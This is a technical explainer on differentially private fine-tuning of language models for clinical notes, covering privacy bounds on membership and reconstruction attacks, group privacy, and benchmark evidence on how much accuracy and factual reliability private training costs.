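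For fine-tuning, μ seems the better main number to report. The noise in DP-SGD is Gaussian, and the combined μ of separate runs on the same data is the square root of the sum of their squared μ's. Terada and colleagues' figure changes with the false positive rate, and a single value is not enough to calculate the privacy loss from further runs. Their figure may still be easier to explain to a hospital board that has already heard of ε.

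### Several notes from one patient

The group privacy rule, which turns a guarantee for one note into a weaker one for a patient with several, comes from removing Mrs Alder's notes one at a time and applying the definition at each step. With two notes, the probability of any result is at most e^ε·(e^ε·p + δ) + δ, where p is its probability with both notes gone. With k notes, the budget is kε, and δ becomes

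δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

As the number of notes per patient grows, the increase in δ can make the guarantee meaningless before the increase in ε does. If the guarantee for each note has ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, a patient with 5 notes has ε = 5 and a δ of nearly 10^-3. With 13 notes, δ exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer limits what an attacker can learn. This is why Ponomareva and colleagues' example with 20 records per user started from a δ of 10^-24.

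The guarantee weakens more slowly under Gaussian differential privacy. Dong and colleagues proved that a μ for one record becomes kμ for k records. An ε of 1 with Gaussian noise corresponds to a μ of 0.27 per note, so 5 notes give a μ of 1.35, which limits an attacker to a 16% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. With 14 notes, the average in Ronaghi and colleagues' primary-care data, the limit rises to 93%. These limits assume the worst case, in which every note pushes the model in the same direction. Notes that doctors have copied forward from earlier visits probably come close to that case.

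### One bound for three kinds of attack

Data-protection guidelines rarely mention membership inference. They talk about re-identifying a person or inferring an attribute, and the public worries about attackers who recover the text itself. Kulynych and colleagues proved that one formula covers all three:

probability of success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The baseline is the attacker's chance of success without access to the model. To see why the formula works, suppose the insurer uses the model to guess Mrs Alder's diagnosis. If her note was not in the training data, the model contains nothing specific to her, so the guess can succeed no more often than the baseline. The trade-off curve applies to any event, including a correct guess, so it limits how much more often the guess can succeed if her note was in the training data. The baseline replaces the false positive rate, so the detection limits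 in the table also apply to an attacker who starts with a 1% chance of guessing correctly.

The protection depends heavily on how easy the guess already was. With Gaussian noise at ε = 8, an attacker who would otherwise guess right 0.01% of the time can be right at most 2% of the time. One who would otherwise be right 20% of the time, perhaps because a fifth of a clinic's patients have the condition, can be right up to about 80% of the time. That 60-point rise is roughly the largest possible from any baseline at this ε.

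Kulynych and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the training algorithm and every record but one, and who has realistic prior beliefs about the missing record. A weaker attacker can only do worse. The figures are averages over those beliefs and over the noise, so an unlucky release can reveal more. They also apply to a single privacy unit, which for the hospital is one note unless it has chosen the patient as the unit. The researchers warn that an organisation could make its risk look small by assuming an unrealistically low baseline.

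A tighter calculation lets developers add less noise for the same risk. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned small GPT-2 models with a private form of LoRA to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They required that no attacker gain more than 15 percentage points at any baseline. With an older conversion based on Rényi accounting, the noise needed left accuracy at 52%, barely above guessing. Their own bound required less noise, and the same training method reached 70%.

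*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) gives still tighter limits and extends them to attackers who target many people at once. Suppose an attacker guesses an attribute of each of 1,000 patients and would get about 10 right (1%) without the model. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the expected number of correct guesses is at most 27. This bound assumes that the patients' data are independent of each other and that neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. Swanberg and colleagues designed the method partly for attackers who try to extract passwords and personal details from privately fine-tuned language models.

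### Why a whole text is harder to recover

Recovering a text is harder than testing for membership because the attacker must choose among an enormous number of possible texts instead of answering one yes-or-no question. The chance of guessing correctly without the model is therefore close to zero. For a random nine-digit patient number, it is one in a billion. With Gaussian noise at ε = 8, the bound from Kulynych and colleagues limits the chance of recovering the number to about 7 in a million. An even chance would require a μ of 6, or an ε of about 43 at δ = 10^-5. By contrast, detecting the membership of half of the training notes at a 1% false positive rate becomes possible at an ε of about 12.

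Recovering a longer text requires a larger ε. If an attacker could guess each of a passage's 100 tokens one time in four, an even chance of getting the whole passage would require an ε of at least about 138. Predictable text, such as a standard list of normal findings, doesn't raise the required ε, because the attacker can fill it in without the model.

Reconstruction is no harder than a membership test when the attacker has only two candidates. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) proves that an algorithm which sufficiently limits exact reconstruction, for every possible pair of candidate records, must also be differentially private. The rest of a note, however long, therefore gives no extra protection against an attacker choosing between "HIV positive" and "HIV negative".

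A short list of candidates can be almost as bad. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) considers an attacker who designs the data distribution and so can list every text that might be in the training set. The attacker runs a membership test on each text and keeps those that pass. To return only real training texts, the test needs a false positive rate well under one in a billion for 50,000 notes. An attacker rarely controls a hospital's data in this way, but a fixed letter template with a few blanks could produce a list short enough to search.

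Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, calculated how large the privacy budget must be for reconstruction to succeed. They consider an attacker who knows every record except one, which consists of d numbers, such as the pixels of an image. They measure privacy with ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, which equals μ²/2 for the Gaussian mechanism. For Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5, ρ is about 1.4.

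Their impossibility result holds for any algorithm with a given ρ and any attack, provided the target is independent of the other records. It limits accuracy through the target's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the attacker is beforehand. If the d numbers are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the limit simplifies to

relative squared error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d).

An attacker who guesses the average every time gets an error of 1. For a record of 1,000 numbers and ρ = 1.4, the error is at least 0.997, so the attacker has learned almost nothing about the record as a whole. The lower bound falls to 0.82 at ρ = 100 and to 0.14 at ρ = 1,000, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 1,200.

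Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also built an attack whose error shrinks in proportion to d/ρ, so reconstruction changes from impossible to practical when ρ is around d. They tested it on photographs of elephants and pandas from the ImageNet collection, shrunk to various sizes, and the error curves for different sizes nearly coincided when plotted against ρ/d. This half of the result is much narrower than the other because it covers only linear regression in which the developer adds noise once, to the finished weights. It has not been extended to DP-SGD or to language models.

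If the data vary in only s independent directions, and the attacker knows which, reconstruction becomes feasible when ρ is around s, even if the record is much longer. Hospital letters probably have a low s for their length, because they follow templates and repeat stock phrases. An attacker who knows the template needs to recover only the few facts that vary, so a budget that protects a 500-word letter as a whole may not protect the one word that names the disease.

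## Benchmark experiments: how much accuracy private fine-tuning costs

No formula converts a signal-to-noise ratio into accuracy, so researchers measure the loss of accuracy directly. They fine-tune a model on a public dataset twice, once with DP-SGD and once without privacy protection, and compare the two scores on test questions.

Most of these experiments use tasks from GLUE, a public collection of language tests. In MNLI, the model labels a sentence as following from another sentence, contradicting it or neither, so random guessing gives about 33% accuracy. In SST-2, it labels snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The privacy unit is always a single example.

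### The results of 2021

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier private models, some with accuracy far below that of ordinary fine-tuning and others with an ε of 100 or more, which guarantees almost no privacy. That paper and a second one, both from October 2021, reported better results.

In the second study, *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with about 350 million parameters. They trained less than 1% as many parameters as the model has. At ε = 6.7, accuracy on MNLI was 87.8%, compared with 90.2% without privacy. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on SST-2, 3.9 on QNLI and 4.8 on QQP, and the average over the four tasks fell from 93.4% to 90.3%. The best earlier private average was 83.9%, with a weaker privacy guarantee of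 ε = 8.

Li and colleagues trained every parameter of the same model and got 86.4% on MNLI at ε = 3 and 87.0% at ε = 8. They kept the standard algorithm but changed the settings. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, large batches with large learning rates scored about 62 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with human-written text on a scale from 0 to 100. The small batches and small learning rates that developers usually use scored considerably lower at the same ε.

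Li and colleagues also turned classification into filling in a blank. They added "It is" and a blank after each film review, and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". This is close to what the model did in pretraining, whereas the usual approach adds an untrained output layer that has to learn from noisy gradients. The change raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-Base, a smaller version of the model, from 86.1% to 91.9% on SST-2 at ε = 3.

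The two groups disagreed about whether training fewer parameters helps. Yu and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 68.5% for full private fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Base and 87.2% for private LoRA. On MNLI, their full fine-tuning reached 53.1%, whereas Li and colleagues got 82.5% with the same model and a stricter privacy budget. Li and colleagues found a bug in how the code of an earlier paper led by Yu handled low-precision numbers, and fixing it brought that paper's SST-2 accuracy into line with their own. The same bug may explain the 68.5% average.

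Other results from Li and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters trained with noise matters less than it seems. On the restaurant task at ε = 8, training all 125 million parameters of GPT-2 gave a BLEU score of 63.2, and LoRA, which trains about 150,000, gave 63.4. Prefix-tuning, which trains about 10 million parameters that steer the frozen model, scored only 49.3, although it scored 68.8 without privacy. LoRA is still worth using because it saves memory.

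They also fine-tuned models on about 130,000 dialogue entries and had people rate the chat replies. The non-private model scored 3.26, the ε = 8 model 3.09 and the ε = 3 model 2.82, compared with 3.74 for replies written by people. The three models' confidence intervals overlap, so the ratings show at most a modest loss.

### Changing where the noise goes

Several newer methods try to add noise where it does the least harm. DP-SelFT, from Sha and colleagues, trains only some of the model's layers, the blocks of computation that text passes through in turn. A commercial language model first writes a pool of texts from a general prompt, such as a request for a film review snippet. On the organisation's own machines, each private example counts as a vote for the text most like it. The algorithm adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the texts with the most votes and labels them by a second noisy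 count. This process uses an ε of 0.3.

DP-SelFT then trains each layer separately on the synthetic texts, adding the most damaging disturbance it can find of the same size as the noise that private training will add. It ranks the layers by their accuracy after this trial and privately trains the best 15 with the rest of the budget. For RoBERTa-Large on MNLI at ε = 5, selecting layers improved accuracy only when the trials included the disturbance. Accuracy was 77.7% when training every layer, 73.7% when selecting layers without the disturbance, and 79.7% when selecting them with it.

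At ε = 5, DP-SelFT raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M, another model of about 350 million parameters, from 64.99% with full private fine-tuning to 67.34%. At ε = 1 the gain was only 0.4 points. These gains are over other private methods, and Sha and colleagues ran no non-private baseline that would show how much accuracy is lost to privacy. The noise is only part of the reason for the low averages, because they trained on just 1,024 examples per task, and one of the four tasks, rating film reviews on a five-point scale, is hard even without privacy.

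Some of the gain may come from the commercial model that wrote the synthetic text. Sha and colleagues tested this by warming up ordinary private LoRA on synthetic text before training it on the private data. With text from GPT-4o, LoRA reached 81.9% on MNLI, and DP-SelFT combined with LoRA reached 82.4% after the same warm-up, so choosing layers added only half a percentage point. The researchers also expect the method to work less well in fields with specialised jargon, because a general prompt may not produce similar text. This concern applies to hospital notes.

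Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, train all the layers but let the weights move in only a few directions. They first fine-tune for one pass through a dataset, saving the weights at intervals, and extract the 32 or 64 directions that account for most of the movement. In private training, they project each example's gradient onto those directions, clip it, add noise and map the result back to the full set of weights. Noise in 64 directions has a length of about 8σC, compared with about 11,000σC for all 125 million parameters of RoBERTa-Base.

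They report 86.8% on MNLI at ε = 4, one point below the 87.8% they got without privacy. But this ε does not cover finding the directions, which also uses data. When they learned the directions privately, with ε = 3 for that step and ε = 1 for the rest, accuracy on MNLI fell to 35.8%, barely above guessing. They conclude that the directions should come from public data, which uses none of the privacy budget. They tried this on two film-review datasets, taking the directions for SST-2 from IMDB and those for IMDB from SST-2. Accuracy was 90.1% on SST-2 and 90.9% on IMDB, 4.9 and 3.3 points below non-private training.

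Their headline figures for these two datasets are higher, at 93.2% and 93.5%, which suggests that the directions used to get them were computed from the training data without noise. If so, the ε of 4 does not cover everything the model learned from the private examples, and the same may be true of the 86.8% on MNLI. The fairer estimate of the accuracy loss is therefore three to five points, and it applies only to an organisation that has public text much like its own.

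*PRISM* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) addresses a weakness of LoRA. LoRA changes each weight matrix by an update Z, which is the product of two thin matrices, A and B. Many pairs of A and B give the same Z, and so the same model. Ordinary private LoRA clips the gradients of A and B and adds noise to them, so the amount of noise that reaches Z depends on which pair the training is using. For example, if Z is square and A and B are equal in magnitude, making A ten times larger and B ten times smaller leaves the model unchanged but makes the noise in Z about seven times larger.

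PRISM works out how each example would change Z, clips that change, and adds noise only in directions that a LoRA update can take. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the noise has a typical length of

(σC / batch size) · √(r(m + n − r)),

where r is the rank, the width of A and B. The choice of pair no longer matters. With 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and a rank of 16, the square root is 178, compared with 1,000 for noise on the whole matrix. PRISM also limits how much the optimiser can amplify the noise when it rescales the gradients.

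Wang and Zhang fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, on eight GLUE tasks and four sets of arithmetic word problems. PRISM's average score was 69.0 out of 100 at ε = 6 and 68.0 at ε = 3, compared with 73.7 without privacy. The standard optimiser, AdamW, scored 75.2 without privacy, and the best non-private method scored 78.2. At ε = 6, PRISM therefore scored 4.7 points below its own non-private version and 9.2 points below the best non-private method.

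The next best private method, a version of LoRA with separate learning rates for the two matrices, was 1.6 points behind PRISM at ε = 6. These runs used one random seed, and two of the arithmetic tests have only about 250 questions. But PRISM also had the best average at three ranks, and on the arithmetic problems with two larger Gemma models, so the small improvement is probably real. Each training step took about twice as long with PRISM.

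### Why measured costs differ so much

In the table below, the RoBERTa-Large run is from Yu and colleagues, the Gemma runs are from Wang and Zhang, and the RoBERTa-Base runs are from Zheng and colleagues. LoRA-RITE is an optimiser designed for LoRA.

| Method and model | Task | ε | Private score | Non-private score | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-style training, RoBERTa-Large | MNLI | 6.7 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 2.4 |
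| PRISM, Gemma-3-4B | 12 tasks | 6 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 4.7 |
| LoRA with AdamW, Gemma-3-4B | 12 tasks | 6 | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| LoRA-RITE, Gemma-3-4B | 12 tasks | 6 | 49.0 | 78.2 | 29.2 |
| LoRA, RoBERTa-Base | MNLI | 4 | 43.3 | 87.8 | 44.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, RoBERTa-Base | MNLI | 4 | 33.5 | 87.8 | 54.3 |

The privacy budget explains little of this. When Li and colleagues raised ε from 3 to 8, RoBERTa-Large gained 0.6 points on MNLI, and PRISM gained 1.0 point between ε = 3 and ε = 6. ε matters more when the model's accuracy is low. In the experiments by Sha and colleagues, raising ε from 1 to 10 in full private fine-tuning increased OPT-350M's accuracy on MNLI from 40.8% to 55.5%, but RoBERTa-Large's only from 76.3% to 78.2%.

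Training settings explain much more. Yu and colleagues got 83.5% on MNLI with private LoRA on RoBERTa-Base, while Zheng and colleagues got 43.3% with the same model, method and rank. Yu and colleagues used a larger ε, 6.7 compared with 4, but this cannot be the main reason for the gap, since Li and colleagues got 82.5% with this model at ε = 3. Zheng and colleagues used batches of 32 and a clipping limit of 10, whereas Li and colleagues recommend large batches and a limit low enough to clip nearly every gradient.

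The noise-to-batch ratio, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in place of the noise multiplier in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, shows the effect of batch size most clearly. It is σ divided by the batch size, or the noise in the averaged gradient as a multiple of the clipping limit. In the hospital's run, with σ = 1 and batches of 1,000, the ratio is 0.001. If the hospital instead used batches of 64 for the same ten passes and the same ε, the Gaussian shortcut gives a σ of about 0.55. The ratio would still rise to 0.0086, so each update would have more than eight times as much noise. The run would also have far more updates, which would make up for part of this, but with a million trained parameters the signal-to-noise ratio over the whole run would fall from 22 to 10.

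The optimiser can matter as much as the batch size. LoRA-RITE was the best of six methods without privacy but the worst with it, losing 32 points of accuracy at ε = 3. Wang and Zhang attribute this to noise distorting the step sizes of adaptive optimisers, as Zhao and colleagues reported for AdamW. Wang and Zhang list a single learning rate per method for each group of tasks, so choosing rates for private training might recover some of the loss.

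Having few records also lowers accuracy, though the effect is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues got 86.3% on MNLI by full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large at ε = 8 with nearly 400,000 examples. Sha and colleagues got 78.2% from the same model at ε = 10 with 1,024. The Gaussian shortcut gives a noise-to-batch ratio of about 0.03 for Sha and colleagues' ε = 5 runs, thirty times the hospital's. But a model trained on so few examples would do worse even with no noise, and without a non-private baseline we can't tell how much of the eight-point gap is due to privacy. Bad settings can also lower accuracy on a large dataset, as they did for Zheng and colleagues, who had the full MNLI data.

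Larger models usually lose less accuracy. On MNLI, Yu and colleagues measured a drop of 4.1 points for RoBERTa-Base and 2.4 for RoBERTa-Large. What the model learned in pretraining also matters. OPT-350M and RoBERTa-Large are about the same size, but at ε = 5, full private fine-tuning on 1,024 MNLI examples gave 47.5% accuracy with OPT-350M and 77.7% with RoBERTa-Large.

Some tasks are easier to learn despite the noise that private training adds. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, private fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on SST-2 and 4.8 points on QQP, even though SST-2 has far fewer training examples. Even with 1,024 examples at ε = 5, RoBERTa-Large reached 94.0% on SST-2. The model learns most of what it needs to judge whether a review is positive during pretraining, but it has to learn more during fine-tuning to compare two sentences.

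For classification with a good pretrained model and tens of thousands of records, a loss of two to five accuracy points is reasonable to expect. If the hospital measures a loss of twenty points, it should check its batch size, learning rate and clipping limit before raising ε.

### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training text and the computing power used. For ordinary pretraining, a common rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues looked for the equivalent under differential privacy. They pretrained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, ranging from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They tried 18 noise-to-batch ratios and three learning rates, always with batches of 1,024, and recorded the error every 100 steps.

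They then used a privacy accountant to calculate which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size would produce each ratio. One set of runs could therefore represent many budgets, assuming that ε and batch size affect the error only through the ratio. Larger batches also average out differences between texts, so the method probably underestimates their benefit.

The computing power for a run is roughly

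6 × parameters × examples per batch × tokens per example × steps.

If this total is fixed, halving the model size allows the batch size to double. When the dataset is large compared with the batch, σ needs to rise only a little to keep ε the same, so doubling the batch nearly halves the noise-to-batch ratio. Ordinary training has no such gain, because up to a certain size one large batch works about as well as several small ones with the same examples, so the extra computing power is more useful for training a larger model.

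The best private models were therefore much smaller. With 10^22 operations, the best model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, good runs used 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues also tested a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, close to what the ordinary rule recommends, on a dataset of 10 million examples. This model did very badly at most budgets. A well-chosen configuration matched the best of their three comparison runs with a fifth of the computing power.

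If the data and ε stay fixed, adding computing power eventually stops helping. With 100 million examples and ε = 1, this happened at around 10^20 operations and a model of 114 million parameters. The hospital would reach its limit with much less computing power. In the next table, which uses the Gaussian shortcut, only the batch size changes. The hospital's 50,000 notes, 500 steps and privacy level (μ of about 0.59) stay the same.

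| Notes per batch | Passes through the data | σ needed | Noise-to-batch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.0022 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0010 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.7 | 0.00084 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 3.1 | 0.00078 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 38 | 0.00076 |

Going from 250 to 1,000 notes per batch halves the noise, but going from 1,000 to 50,000 removes only another quarter and takes fifty times the computing power. Adding data alone also has limited benefit. With 500,000 notes, the hospital gets the full tenfold drop in noise only if it also uses batches of 10,000. With batches of 1,000, the noise falls by a factor of 2.3 at most. McKenna and colleagues also found that increasing ε, data or computing power brings diminishing returns unless the other two grow with it. They estimate that a billion-parameter model, the size of Google's VaultGemma, would ideally be trained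 on text from a billion people at an ε of about 10.

McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning as an open question. Their advice on batch size should carry over, because it follows from the privacy accounting alone, but their advice on model size probably does not. In private pretraining, a model has to learn everything from noisy gradients, and a larger model needs more text. In fine-tuning, a model starts with what it learned from public text, and larger models have learned more. This would explain why Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both got their best private results from their largest models. A hospital with 50,000 notes is also more likely to run short of data than of computing power, so it has little to gain from a smaller model.

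### Protecting a patient instead of a note

McKenna and colleagues point out that when the guarantee is for each person, the size of the dataset has to be the number of people, not the number of examples. Suppose the hospital's 50,000 notes come from 3,571 patients with 14 notes each (the average in Ronaghi and colleagues' primary-care data). The hospital wants to give each patient the protection that each note had before, a μ of 0.59.

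The hospital could keep sampling notes and rely on group privacy. Each note's μ must then be 0.042, which raises σ from 1 to about 10.7. Alternatively, it could sample about 71 patients per step, combine the gradients of each patient's notes and clip the result. σ can then stay at 1, but the hospital divides the noise by 71 instead of 1,000. Either way, each update has 11 to 14 times as much noise. With a million trained parameters, the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio over the run falls from 29 to 2. To get back to 29, the hospital would need 14 times as many patients, or a μ of 8.2 per patient, which is an ε of about 68.

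The real accuracy loss is probably smaller when the hospital clips by patient. Averaging the gradients from a patient's notes before clipping cancels some of what is specific to each note, so more of the clipped gradient reflects what the notes have in common. This helps least when the notes are nearly identical.

Keeping one note per patient gives the same limit of 2, and the model trains on much less text. A cap works better when a few people account for most of the data. In the Enron emails that Chua, Huang and colleagues used, a cap of two emails per sender would keep everything from at least half the senders and remove almost everything from the most prolific one. The cap does little harm if that person's emails are repetitive, and more if they cover topics nobody else wrote about.

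The accuracy lost from having fewer protected units depends on the task. RoBERTa-Large scored about eight points lower on MNLI with 1,024 examples than with nearly 400,000, and that drop includes the loss from having less text to learn from. A strong pretrained model might therefore lose only a few points on a simple classification task when the number of protected units falls fourteenfold. Drafting whole letters is harder, and a hospital that wants patient-level protection should test it at that level, because a note-level benchmark will make the loss look too small.

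## Experiments on generated text and factual accuracy

Most benchmark scores for private fine-tuning come from models that choose between two or three labels. The hospital wants a model that drafts letters, and a letter can read well and still give the wrong dose. The usual scores for private text generation do not detect such errors. Yu and colleagues' best private GPT-2 model scored 43.8 on BLEU at ε = 6.8, compared with 48.1 for their non-private baseline, but BLEU measures only word overlap with a reference text.

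Perplexity, another common measure, shows how well a model predicts the next token. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 1. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* to score models trained on medical records. They used a fixed template to turn each row of a table of 101,766 hospital stays into a paragraph, then privately fine-tuned four models on about 73,000 of the paragraphs. A second, smaller model adjusted the clipping limits and the noise during training. For GPT-2 at ε = 0.5, this lowered perplexity from 2.14 to 1.49. But most of the wording is the same in every paragraph, so a model can score well by learning the template while getting the patient's details wrong. The stated budgets are also doubtful because the privacy accounting omits what the smaller model learns from the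 private gradients, the same flaw as in Yang's algorithm.

### False claims after private fine-tuning

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested factual accuracy directly by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, to write a Wikipedia article from its title. GPT-J's pretraining data ends in 2020, so they collected 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that appeared later. To have enough examples for private training, they mixed these with 20,000 random articles, most of which GPT-J had probably seen in pretraining. The private runs used LoRA and batches of 4,096.

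Each model then wrote articles on the new topics. A separate language model split these into individual claims and checked each one against the real article on the same topic. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J without fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy, old articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
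| Fine-tuned without privacy, all articles | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16, all articles | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8, all articles | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning without privacy raised the score by four to five points, and private training lost most of that gain. The drop from the non-private model was statistically significant in three of the four cases. In the fourth, ε = 16 on the AI articles, the difference was significant when Ramesh and colleagues counted every generated article separately (p = 0.009) but not when they compared the models topic by topic (p = 0.079). The second test is safer because several articles on one topic are not independent.

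At ε = 8 the model scored 1.3 points below the untuned GPT-J on AI articles, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the model fine-tuned only on old articles scored lower still. Private training probably taught the model very little about the new topics rather than harming it. The model still wrote nearly as much about them, with 10.2 claims per AI article at ε = 8 compared with 11.1 without privacy. A model that left out what it had not learned would be much safer for a hospital.

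The automatic scores are a rough guide. When Ramesh and colleagues used a DeepSeek model as the judge, the non-private model led by 1.7 points on the science articles with cautious sampling. With more random sampling, the lead disappeared, with scores of 45.5 without privacy, 45.5 at ε = 16 and 45.8 at ε = 8.

Human raters found a larger loss. Five computer science graduate students checked claims about 30 AI topics, half of which were topics where both the non-private model and the ε = 16 model had scored at least 50%. On these stronger topics, the raters found support in the real article for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. On the weaker topics, they found support for 19% and 9%. The gap was smaller when the raters judged whether claims were true, regardless of whether the article supported them. They judged 51% of the non-private model's claims and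 43% of the private model's to be true on the stronger topics, and 18% and 17% on the weaker ones. The raters also agreed with the automatic judge less often on the private model's text, so the automatic scores may understate the loss, though 30 topics is a small sample.

Some errors recurred across repeated prompts. The private models kept describing AlphaEvolve, a Google system that designs algorithms, as a video game, and gave details of its weapons and development studio. The non-private model was also wrong, but closer, describing it as a tool for generating molecular structures.

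### Flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' next-token probabilities. At each position, they measured the size of the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Private fine-tuning made this set larger, and more so at ε = 8 than at ε = 16. The model spreads probability over more tokens, some of which begin false statements.

A toy model shows how noise can lead to false statements. It learned only which word follows which, from 200 statements about what a person eats and where. Of the 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true. Noise added to the word-pair counts gave some probability to pairs that never occurred in the data, and the share of false statements rose with the amount of noise.

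Flatter predictions did little harm to GPT-J's existing knowledge. On 250 articles from its pretraining data, the models scored 30.4 without privacy, 29.5 at ε = 16 and 30.6 at ε = 8, and the differences were not significant. The tokens that the private and non-private models rated likely were also more similar on old text than on new text. The noise seems to flatten predictions on old topics without changing the order of likely tokens, while on new topics it moves probability to wrong answers.

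Private pretraining does more harm. VaultGemma, which Google pretrained at ε = 2, scored 39.5 on the science articles, compared with 50.4 for a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that cannot have seen the articles, scored 39.1, which was not significantly different from VaultGemma's score when the test counted every response separately. No non-private model matches VaultGemma in both size and training data, so part of the gap to Gemma 3 may have causes other than private training.

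### Length, grammar and variety

Private training also changes how much a model writes. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) fine-tuned five models of up to 14 billion parameters, both without privacy and at ε = 1, 5 and 10, and reported detailed results for three of them. The training texts were 6,000 interviews with people who knew someone who had died, 10,000 book summaries and about 14,000 Reddit posts on mental health.

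The paper's abstract gives the loss of length at ε = 1 as at least 77%, but that figure is how much longer the non-private texts were. The smallest cut was in Reddit posts, whose average length fell from 145 tokens to 82, or 43%. The largest was in interviews, which fell from 184 tokens to 31, or 83%. Grammar scores fell by 9% to 40%, and the variety of word pairs by 10% to 29%. Without privacy, the generated texts were about as long as the originals.

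Flatter predictions might explain the short texts. A model stops when it produces an end marker, and an average length of 184 tokens corresponds to a chance of about 0.5% of stopping at each token. If noise raises that chance to about 3%, the average falls to 31 tokens. Training settings probably also matter, since Çano and Habernal used batches of only 8 or 16. Ramesh and colleagues used much larger batches, and the articles their models generated at ε = 8 were only 7% to 11% shorter than the non-private ones.

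Classification accuracy on the interviews barely reflected these changes. Çano and Habernal trained a classifier on the generated interviews to identify the cause of death from 44 options. With the interviews that had shrunk to 31 tokens, accuracy fell only from 88% to 87%, because more than 95% of the real interviews name the cause outright. For book summaries, which rarely name their genre, accuracy across 227 genres fell from 31–40% to about 10%.

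### Clinical, legal and financial text

*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) reports the published experiment closest to the hospital's case. Dufour and Duncan fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 44,778 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records. The model had to assign each summary diagnosis codes from the 50 most common. They measured F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds. Micro-F1 pools all the codes, and macro-F1 gives each code equal weight. The last column is calculated from the error rates they report.

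| Privacy budget | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Wrong decisions per note, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 0.258 | 0.257 | 17 |
| ε = 4 | 0.279 | 0.275 | 14 |
| ε = 6 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 12 |
| No privacy | 0.521 | 0.499 | 5 |

The average note has 4.5 codes, so a model that assigned none would make fewer wrong decisions than any of the private models. Such a model would be useless, so F1 is the better score, but the last column roughly shows how many false diagnoses a human coder would have to remove.

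Micro-F1 fell by 42% at ε = 6 and by half at ε = 2, far more than the two to five points typical of benchmark classification. Some of the loss may be avoidable. Dufour and Duncan ran one random seed with little tuning, and one 48-gigabyte chip limited their batch size. They also cut every note to its first 512 tokens, about 17% of the average summary, though this affected the non-private model too. But Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss in *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?*, more than 40% of micro-F1 on the same 50 codes.

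There is less evidence from law and finance. *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that a BERT model trained privately on about 13 gigabytes of legal text at ε = 5 did up to 2% better than the baselines on CaseHOLD, a test of matching court rulings to the cases that cite them. This was pretraining, with far more text than most organisations have for fine-tuning.

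*When FinTech Meets Privacy* (2025) describes private models that classify the sentiment of financial text. On two of its four datasets, a private model built on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored nearly twice as high as Llama 2 before fine-tuning. On three of the datasets, F1 rose with ε up to a point and then fell. A higher ε means less noise, which should not make a model worse. The experiment changed only ε, so the fall probably comes from chance or from other settings that suited only some budgets.

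### Why rare facts are lost

Better settings can recover some accuracy, but a private model cannot learn a fact that appears in only one record under any settings. Suppose Mrs Alder's note is the only one to mention a bad reaction between two drugs, and a model trained without it would name that reaction 0.1% of the time when asked. The privacy guarantee applies to this useful fact just as it does to a secret, so with the hospital's noise (μ of about 0.59), a model trained with the note can name the reaction at most 0.6% of the time.

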